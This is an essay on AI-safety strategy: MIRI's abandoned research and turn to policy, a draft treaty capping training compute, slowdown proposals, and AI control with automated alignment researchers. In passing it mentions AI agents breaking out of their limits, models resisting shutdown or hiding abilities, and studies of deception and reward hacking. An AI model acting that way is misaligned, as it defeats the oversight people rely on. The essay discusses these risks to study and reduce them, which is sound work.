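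Soares reported that some people at MIRI hoped the work would eventually let them tackle the whole list of basic alignment problems. According to a footnote, this meant the requirements for an AGI that performs limited tasks, not for a sovereign. None of the researchers expected the work "to die soon". But MIRI kept the technical details private, and Soares acknowledged that the case for the research rested mostly on abstract arguments rather than demonstrations.

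### The failure MIRI reported in 2020

Two years later, MIRI's leaders no longer thought the research was promising enough to be their main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". One reason was that, in his view, the researchers were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed.

Soares didn't know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Researchers with different ideas would have much reason to expect failure too only if the subject is inherently difficult. Outsiders can't easily judge which is right, because MIRI never published most of the work.

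MIRI had lost confidence in the research its leaders had been most excited about, and it had no replacement. The leaders remained as pessimistic as before about most proposals from other researchers. Soares still had some hope for the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the project. MIRI also continued to publish mathematical work on what an agent is and how it should reason. The report was not an assessment of the whole plan, and it did not say that a task AGI would be the wrong thing to build.

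### Possible in principle, but too slow

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of mostly anonymous guests, in a conversation that MIRI published that November. When one guest asked what he would have alignment researchers work on instead if he could dictate it, he said he didn't know. He saw no way out "through hard work alone" and thought people should prepare for a miracle, by which he meant a welcome discovery that his picture of the problem was wrong.

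He still thought a task AGI was possible in principle. His example was an AI that is superhuman at designing proteins and nanomachines but corrigible enough not to want to improve itself. It would also be worse than a person at psychological manipulation, because its makers had asked it not to think much about that subject. This is close to Arbital's behaviorist genie, which is allowed to model human minds only in a few simple ways.

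When a guest asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, Yudkowsky said it was technical, but his explanation also depended on a deadline. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and somebody else to follow within about a year. A couple of years after that, he expected the technology to reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that had stolen the code. He thought it would take a miracle to align AGI in two years, even if the leading developer kept the technology to itself for that long.

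One guest suggested a slower route. People could design nanomachines roughly as they would without AI, and use AI only to speed up steps they already knew how to check. Yudkowsky objected that the speeding-up would introduce errors, and that somebody using stolen code and an easier method would end the world first, some 50 years of ordinary research before the careful method was ready. If he was right about the timing, a long enough delay would remove the second objection.

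But Yudkowsky didn't expect a delay. When a guest asked whether making the public afraid of AI research could help, he answered that it might gain three months or two years, and that officials might respond by deciding that their own country had to build AGI first. The guest replied that public opposition had surely slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky said that the public had rejected the good uses along with the bad ones and had driven the research abroad. He had once written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but he said that Earth "was never going to go down that route".

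### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, while TIME (2023) reported that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat". A MIRI colleague clarified at the time that the post's title and last answer were jokes, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The rest was sincere, but MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger and did not require its researchers to adopt the post's attitude.

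*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarizes the post's argument as follows. Humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. People should therefore try to raise the logarithm of the odds of survival, and thinking of this as dying with dignity will help them do it. On a logarithmic scale, improving the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:500 counts as much as improving them from 1:10 to 1:5, so work can be worthwhile even when success is very unlikely. The reply objects mainly to the claim that thinking in terms of dignity will help, arguing that "dignity" is a depressing goal and may make people work less well.

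MIRI's researchers didn't all share Yudkowsky's pessimism. The colleague had surveyed them about a year earlier, and five responded. Three put the risk at 66%, 70% and 70%, which left a substantial chance of avoiding disaster, while the other two put it at 96% and 98%. These five may not represent the whole staff.

Some of this pessimism was older. According to the same colleague, a newspaper reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the participants seemed cooperative and well informed. He later lowered his estimate again, because the political situation had worsened and because he had come to think that some of the important participants understood the problem less well than he had believed.

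### What *AGI Ruin* does not claim

Yudkowsky began *AGI Ruin*, published later in 2022, by saying he would accept any method that gave a significant chance of leaving survivors. He wasn't asking for a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in building an AGI that wasn't roughly certain to kill everyone, and that developers who managed that could probably bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort.

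He also didn't think alignment was impossible for human scientists. He thought that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky's example of such an idea came from the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through a mathematical function. For decades, most researchers used a complicated function called a sigmoid, which makes networks with many layers hard to train. They eventually discovered that a much simpler function, the ReLU, works far better, and adopted it. The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Yudkowsky feared that the builders of the first AGI would have to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids.

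The textbook is a thought experiment, not evidence that simple solutions exist. Yudkowsky assumed they do and argued that people won't find them soon enough without making a fatal mistake first. He expected ordinary science to succeed if it had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

Yudkowsky treated the deadline and the single attempt as separate problems, either of which would be terrifying by itself. A halt to AI development would extend the deadline, but researchers would still have to get the first dangerous system right. *AGI Ruin* argues that even an agreement among all the powerful developers would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

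### Recommending a plan with little hope of success

In late 2022, when someone asked online what MIRI's plan was, a MIRI employee gave separate answers for companies pushing AI forward and for MIRI itself. The employee said the companies should look for the pivotal act that is easiest to align, among those big enough to end the acute risk period. The employee thought that any organisation trying to build AGI needed a plan of this kind.

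The employee cited a principle from Arbital that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that is sufficient. This means the plan that requires the least dangerous *thinking* from the AI, which may not be the one whose physical steps look safest. For example, an AI that searches every field of knowledge for a way to reach its goal is more dangerous than one that searches a single field. The designers would make wider searches rare and visible, require the operators' permission before each one, and have the operators check the results before the AI continues.

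MIRI had no comparable plan for solving alignment. The employee said MIRI would make sure any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" had funding, whether or not the work took place there. MIRI would put all its effort behind an idea that offered significant hope, as it had with the research of 2017 to 2020. Several ideas met the lower standard, but none met the higher one.

One reader objected to giving this advice to AI companies. The reader argued that humanity might need a pivotal act, but that carrying one out takes extremely good judgement, and researchers who make AI more powerful have already shown poor judgement by doing so. This objection is serious because the people in a position to follow the advice are those who decided to build AGI despite the danger, and the advice may encourage them to see themselves as the ones who should act.

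### What changed after ChatGPT

MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and explained why in a January 2024 strategy update. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, which it considered obviously difficult to reach and enforce. By 2023, MIRI had become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about political action.

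The technical outlook worsened partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. Their success with such simple methods suggested that developers might reach AGI with few or no new algorithms. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median estimate put AGI nine years away. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said he had started the field early so that people would have less need to rush, and added, "I consider myself to have failed."

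Meanwhile, the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which called for a halt to large AI training runs, was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

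MIRI therefore made policy and public communication its main priorities. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. In 2021, Yudkowsky had doubted that public fear would help and thought a worldwide shutdown was unrealistic. The reaction to ChatGPT showed that he had underestimated how reasonably the public and politicians would respond to a warning, but it didn't show that governments would agree to a halt. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but still more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

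MIRI still aimed to end the acute risk period, but no longer relied on an AGI to do it. Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky didn't think people should even attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted people to become more intelligent first, for example through uploading, and the enhanced people to then work on alignment. This resembles Arbital's upload example, except that people would have to invent the scanner without a genie.

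Copying or enhancing a human mind also seemed much less risky to Soares than developing AI, and he thought success would be easier to recognise. Regulators may find it hard to tell when AI developers have learned enough to proceed safely.

Lisa Thiergart, who also worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She supported a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI's greatest strength in the longer run was research. She wanted more of that research to be empirical and useful to regulators, for example by showing how to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She also expected more to come from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from new laws in the next one to three years.

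### Limited AI in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that developers can't choose a system's goals. This argument applies to a task AGI as well as to a sovereign. If developers can't choose a system's goals, they can't give it a small goal either. Limiting its job would then provide little protection, because the system might not care about the job.

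MIRI's Max Harms is a little more hopeful about corrigibility, at least as a target for people who insist on building AGI. Like the employee who gave advice in late 2022, he recommends the least bad option to people who won't stop.

### Whether MIRI generalised from its own failure

A commenter on the 2024 update thought that MIRI had given up too early. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and said that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem can't be solved in time. Shared assumptions held back physicists in the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed carrier of light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but couldn't let go of their old notions of space and time. Einstein abandoned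 those notions, and progress that had seemed impossible came suddenly.

The commenter worried that MIRI was treating its own concepts as correct and concluding from their failure that everybody else would fail too. The commenter thought a solution might take ten years or much less, and wanted more people to work from different starting points instead of moving into policy.

MIRI's record supports only part of this criticism. Its leaders were already pessimistic about other approaches before their own research failed in 2020, partly because they expected an AI's skill to carry over to new situations better than its obedience. The failure extended that pessimism to their own research. But MIRI judged its own research and everyone else's with the same concepts, and if those concepts are wrong, its low opinion of the alternatives may be wrong too. Soares had listed a flaw in the theory as one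 possible reason for the failure.

The example of Einstein also has limits. It shows that a bad assumption can keep a field stuck, but physicists had no deadline and could survive any number of failed experiments. A sudden breakthrough in alignment would have to arrive before a dangerous AGI does, and its discoverers would have to recognise it as correct without a full-scale test.

Another commenter warned that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was hopelessly hard and researchers then appeared to make progress, real or not, MIRI could lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else. Others answered that MIRI should say what it believes and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A respondent from MIRI added that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time.

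## The turn to a treaty and government limits

Instead of relying on a pivotal act, governments could try to agree to stop the race, so that nobody has to build an AGI to end it. In 2022, Yudkowsky expected this to fail. In item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, he argued that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Over time, weaker groups would become able to destroy the world with less computing power. If every powerful developer held back, that would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

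After MIRI turned to policy in 2023, some of its researchers tried to work out what such a stop would require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that could last for decades. They estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Both estimates fit Yudkowsky's argument, so the draft covers chips, algorithms and every country. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will didn't exist.

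### A coalition led by two rivals

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Below it, a technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of this body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

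Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while non-members normally couldn't buy the chips or the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues expected the two powers to bring in nearly every other country, using sanctions where necessary. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for AI.

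### One training run under the rules

The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer does while adjusting a model. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
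| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

These limits were strict even by 2025 standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

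Suppose a company wants to spend 2 × 10²³ FLOP on a new translation model, using 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, this would take about nine days. It would go as follows:

1. The company uses more than 16 H100s, so its chips must be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can enter.
2. Before training starts, the government gives the technical body access to all the code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP.
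3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the company uses only techniques from an approved list. Both have to agree in writing, and either can refuse.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model. If the model shows worrying abilities, it can order a pause.
5. Afterwards, it can test the finished model and use the results to decide whether the limits are still low enough.

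The company could not spend the same amount on improving a model that predates the treaty, because that would be twice the limit for such work.

Somebody could also attempt the run in secret on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored. These cost about $500,000 in 2025. The run would take about five months, so a small hidden group could break the reporting rule fairly easily. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, where the forbidden range begins, would take two years.

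### Registering chips and restricting research

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in its territory, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register with serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

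New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre.

Inspectors would then have to check how owners use their chips. Running an existing model (inference) would remain legal, but large-scale training would not. With 2025's methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so requiring slow cables would allow inference but prevent most training. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

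None of this would be enough if algorithms kept improving. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a 10²² FLOP run would match what a 10²⁴ FLOP run achieves today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing power required by a factor of 7.2.

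The draft therefore restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Officials would interview people who had worked in restricted fields, track where they went next, and put auditors in organisations where forbidden work would be easy to hide.

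Scher and colleagues acknowledged that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they thought it might be feasible here because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They conceded that a different approach to AI might need just a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would be much harder to detect. This is the draft's weakest point, because a single unpublished idea could make the limits on training ineffective even if no chips were moved.

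### Inspections and the use of force

Governments would use satellites and spies to look for cheating, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If they suspected a site, they could ask for a challenge inspection. The Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the host country would then have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China both sit on the Council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence, the inspectors already in declared facilities, and the threat of force.

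The draft explicitly allows a member to sabotage a project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre if there is credible evidence that the project is trying to build superintelligence. Force would be a last resort after sanctions and diplomacy, except in an emergency. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack. The Council would review each attack afterwards.

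This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors described, but adds written conditions for when an attack is allowed. Scher and colleagues cited the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. A treaty could clarify what would provoke an attack, but a nuclear-armed government might still retaliate if attacked.

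Governments might also have little time to decide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, working at the efficiency assumed above, could do 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. If a country expelled the inspectors from such a site, the others would have to act within days or weeks.

Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips and the factories instead. A country that wanted to break the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. The researchers chose monitoring because it lets people keep the benefits of existing AI, and because they were optimistic that inspectors could make it work.

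### Chips that can't train

In October 2026, the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen colleagues published a plan that compromises between monitoring chips and destroying them. Fithian and Holliday describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. The pause would last about ten years.

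This would make verification easier, since a country with a million inference-only chips still couldn't use them to train a frontier model efficiently. But the chips that already exist would remain. Scher and colleagues had considered the objection that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, and answered that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

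Neither design deals fully with existing AI models. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anybody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model had been trained, governments would have to control what people do with models they already have, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to make this necessary. By the end of 2026, the head of Anthropic was calling for limits on the use of AI models to develop their successors. If models can already speed up that work substantially, the 2025 draft is too permissive, and people could still use those models on inference-only chips to look for better algorithms.

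### Who would hold the power

A system that registers every large group of chips, tracks researchers from job to job and can switch off data centres could help an authoritarian government. Two countries would also have a veto over a technology that affects everyone. Critics of pivotal acts objected to giving one small group this kind of control.

Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think it is smaller than the risk of carrying on. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and nobody might ever be able to remove them. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries as safeguards.

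Their comparison depends on somebody being able to align a superintelligence. MIRI's leaders think nobody is close to doing so. If they are right, the danger on the present path is extinction, and there may be no dictator to fear. For people who share that view, almost any treaty that works is better than the race. People who think alignment is likely to succeed have to compare two concentrations of power, and may reasonably prefer neither.

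One advantage of a treaty over a secret project is that governments would know what they had agreed to and could introduce it in stages, starting with transparency measures and adding limits as trust grows. This is closer to Critch's pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. Governments could also find and repair some failures, whereas a pivotal act has to work the first time. But a treaty has to keep working for as long as the danger lasts. With a 3% chance of collapse each year, it would have only about a 54% chance of lasting twenty years.

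### How the halt could end

A halt only gains time, so somebody has to decide what would make it safe to continue. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving the problems they set themselves.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
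- A single AI project, under worldwide monitoring, proceeds with due caution.

They leave the details open. The first two conditions are hard to judge, because researchers would be working mainly with systems too weak to be dangerous. A good record on those problems might not carry over to a superintelligence, the same difficulty that undermined the task AGI. Experts could also agree and be wrong. And since the Council works by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to stop.

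The halt might also end because it was failing. If a government suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence, its leaders would have to decide whether to keep to the treaty or abandon it and race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but cannot rule it out.

#### Making people more intelligent first

Soares and Yudkowsky would use the time to enhance human intelligence before anyone attempts to align a superintelligence. Arbital already counted a large enough enhancement as a pivotal act. One method is embryo selection, in which parents use genetic tests to choose among embryos, and another is uploading. The hope is that the resulting people would find solutions that today's researchers can't, and would be better at recognising wrong ones. They would also start with human minds and motives, so nobody would have to give them values from scratch, although copying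 or altering a mind could damage it.

Human intelligence enhancement suits a halt to AI development better than a race, because children born after embryo selection would need at least twenty years before they could do original research. A treaty would also partly address Byrnes's worry that more geniuses would mainly advance dangerous AI, because it would forbid that work. But enhancement would still produce more people who could find a new approach to AI in secret.

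The long wait makes the research limits more important. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year for twenty years, the computing power required for a given ability would fall by a factor of more than three billion. That trend shouldn't be trusted so far ahead, but it shows that limits on chips alone would not provide enough time. If the treaty slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual speed, the factor over twenty years would be only nine. Enhanced researchers would still face a first critical try, because greater intelligence doesn't let anyone rehearse an irreversible event.

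#### Building up slowly under supervision

The rival view is that researchers will learn more by continuing to build AI, slowly and under supervision, than by stopping. Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that developers can learn from each generation of models what to correct in the next. On this view, a long halt would prevent them from studying more capable systems, while hidden projects and cheaper computing gradually increased the danger. AI systems could also do much of the safety research, according to this view.

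Scher and colleagues answer that developers might pass the point of danger without noticing, because they can't predict what a new model will be able to do. They also doubt that early AGIs could solve alignment quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them would be more dangerous. They consider slow progress an irresponsible gamble, though they don't claim it is certain to fail. They think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough.

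The two sides may agree more than they appear to, since the fourth exit condition is itself a slow, supervised project. They disagree about how much people must understand before the project starts and whether it can coexist with competitors.

### What slowing down would change

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI progress had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he followed it with an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposed that:

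- companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
- independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones;
- outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's;
- companies possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

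Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Slowing AI development postpones Yudkowsky's deadline but doesn't remove it. Suppose a dangerous AI is ten generations of models away and each generation takes six months, so it will arrive in five years. If every generation also has to wait 90 days, it will arrive in about seven and a half. Those extra years might be very valuable, but the AI will still arrive whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Under a halt, developers can't continue until they have met the exit conditions, however long that takes. The government's power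 to block unsafe models could turn Amodei's slowdown into a halt, but only if the testers can recognise the danger.

His critics doubted this. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might continue as before with official approval. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the proposed waiting periods would still allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically.

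Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, liked many of the proposals but questioned whether Anthropic would support them. He said the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. His criticism is a reason to judge the company by the bills it supports from now on, but it is not evidence about whether the proposals would work.

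Others want a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before another warning. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. The law would go further than Amodei's plan, but it would bind only one of the two countries that MIRI's draft depends on.

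### How far governments have moved

The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but sets no limit on training.

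A few days earlier, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. At the United Nations that month, other leaders also called for a slower pace and more coordination. In *Statement* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous technologies, Aguirre welcomed this but wanted practical solutions.

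The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims of the dialogue as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

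These measures resemble the first stage of MIRI's proposal, in which governments build confidence and become more open with each other. But neither government has described them as steps towards a halt. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and anything that would control or stifle it. Xi has called for more international cooperation, but mainly to spread AI to more countries.

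US chip policy may make a treaty harder to verify. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The restrictions may slow China's AI companies for now, but MIRI's plan for tracking chips relies on a handful of suppliers, and a separate Chinese industry would give inspectors a second supply chain to watch.

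## The turn to supervised AI labour and AI control

AI companies keep building more capable systems while governments discuss limits, and many safety researchers want to use those systems to work on alignment. Large numbers of weaker AIs would do ordinary research under supervision, and each generation would help people make the next one safe. This strategy involves no decisive act and no AGI that people fully trust.

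"AI control" is the part of the strategy that deals with the lack of trust in the AIs. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that companies should adopt safety measures that would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if a misaligned model deliberately tried to defeat them. Redwood Research thought companies could do this without a fundamental breakthrough, but claimed this only for "early transformatively useful AIs", the first ones able to do a great deal of valuable work. The strategy therefore offers no protection against an AI capable enough to outwit everyone supervising it.

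### Building a researcher first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith wrote that he used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to align a superintelligence, and that this was the wrong question. He now asks how hard it would be to build an "alignment MVP", an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The term is based on the researcher Jan Leike's idea of a minimum viable product for alignment.

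Carlsmith argued that building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People might also manage it when they couldn't yet build an aligned superintelligence, and the AIs could then help with the rest. He also expects disaster if AIs accelerate the development of more powerful AIs while a small number of slow humans do all the safety work.

The alignment MVP resembles MIRI's minimal aligned AGI, since both have only the abilities needed for one purpose. But MIRI's system had to be able to end the acute risk period, which might require nanotechnology, while Carlsmith's only has to match the best human alignment researchers.

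### The two plans compared

| Step | Task AGI | Supervised AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the job | One act big enough to stop every rival | Many research jobs, none decisive by itself |
| Describing it | The system has to acquire the intended goal before it acts | People can reject bad work and ask again |
| Restraining the system | Designers build limits into its goals and planning | People also limit what it has the opportunity to do |
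| Correcting it | It has to accept shutdown even when it could resist | It should be too weak to resist successfully |
| Running it | Once, irreversibly | Many times, followed by a handover to stronger systems |

Supervisors would rely less on the AI's motives. They wouldn't need to know whether a model would resist shutdown if it were stronger, as long as they knew it couldn't resist now. Abilities are usually easier to test than motives, although a model might hide some of what it can do.

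They would also have many more tries. If an AI designs a bad experiment, they can throw it away and ask for another. But this helps only if they can tell good work from bad, because more attempts won't fix a mistake that nobody notices. The other new requirement is the handover, since the supervisors will eventually face systems that their controls can't contain.

### Which research people can judge

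Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, which he calls "number go up", they only have to check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they can run experiments and verify mathematics, and this has worked well in fields such as physics and biology. In "conceptual" research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and experts often still disagree.

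Alignment includes all three kinds. The first includes lowering a model's score on a test of deception, and the second includes finding out why training on insecure code changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that a new model is safe belongs mostly to the third.

Carlsmith wants to first automate the research that is easier to judge, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. He suggests, for example, an experiment in which physicists who know little about string theory try to reproduce recent results in that field with help from an AI that has never seen those results. A method of supervision that worked there might help people supervise alignment research they couldn't judge alone.

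### Anthropic's automated researchers

The most encouraging results so far come from research where progress can be scored. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, reduced faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

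In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader test. They chose ten faults, including deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
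2. It proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. Another AI checks the code, and rejects it if it uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small model for about half an hour on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five tests of the fault. It disqualifies the method if the model has become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
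6. The agents start again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. The best method for each fault closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). These methods also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults the humans had worked on. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

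The size of the agents' advantage on deception depends heavily on whether one compares averages or best methods. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues thought the results supported a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

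The researchers then tried a small version of the handover between generations. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

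This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was trying to do better on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through much more training on other tasks, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

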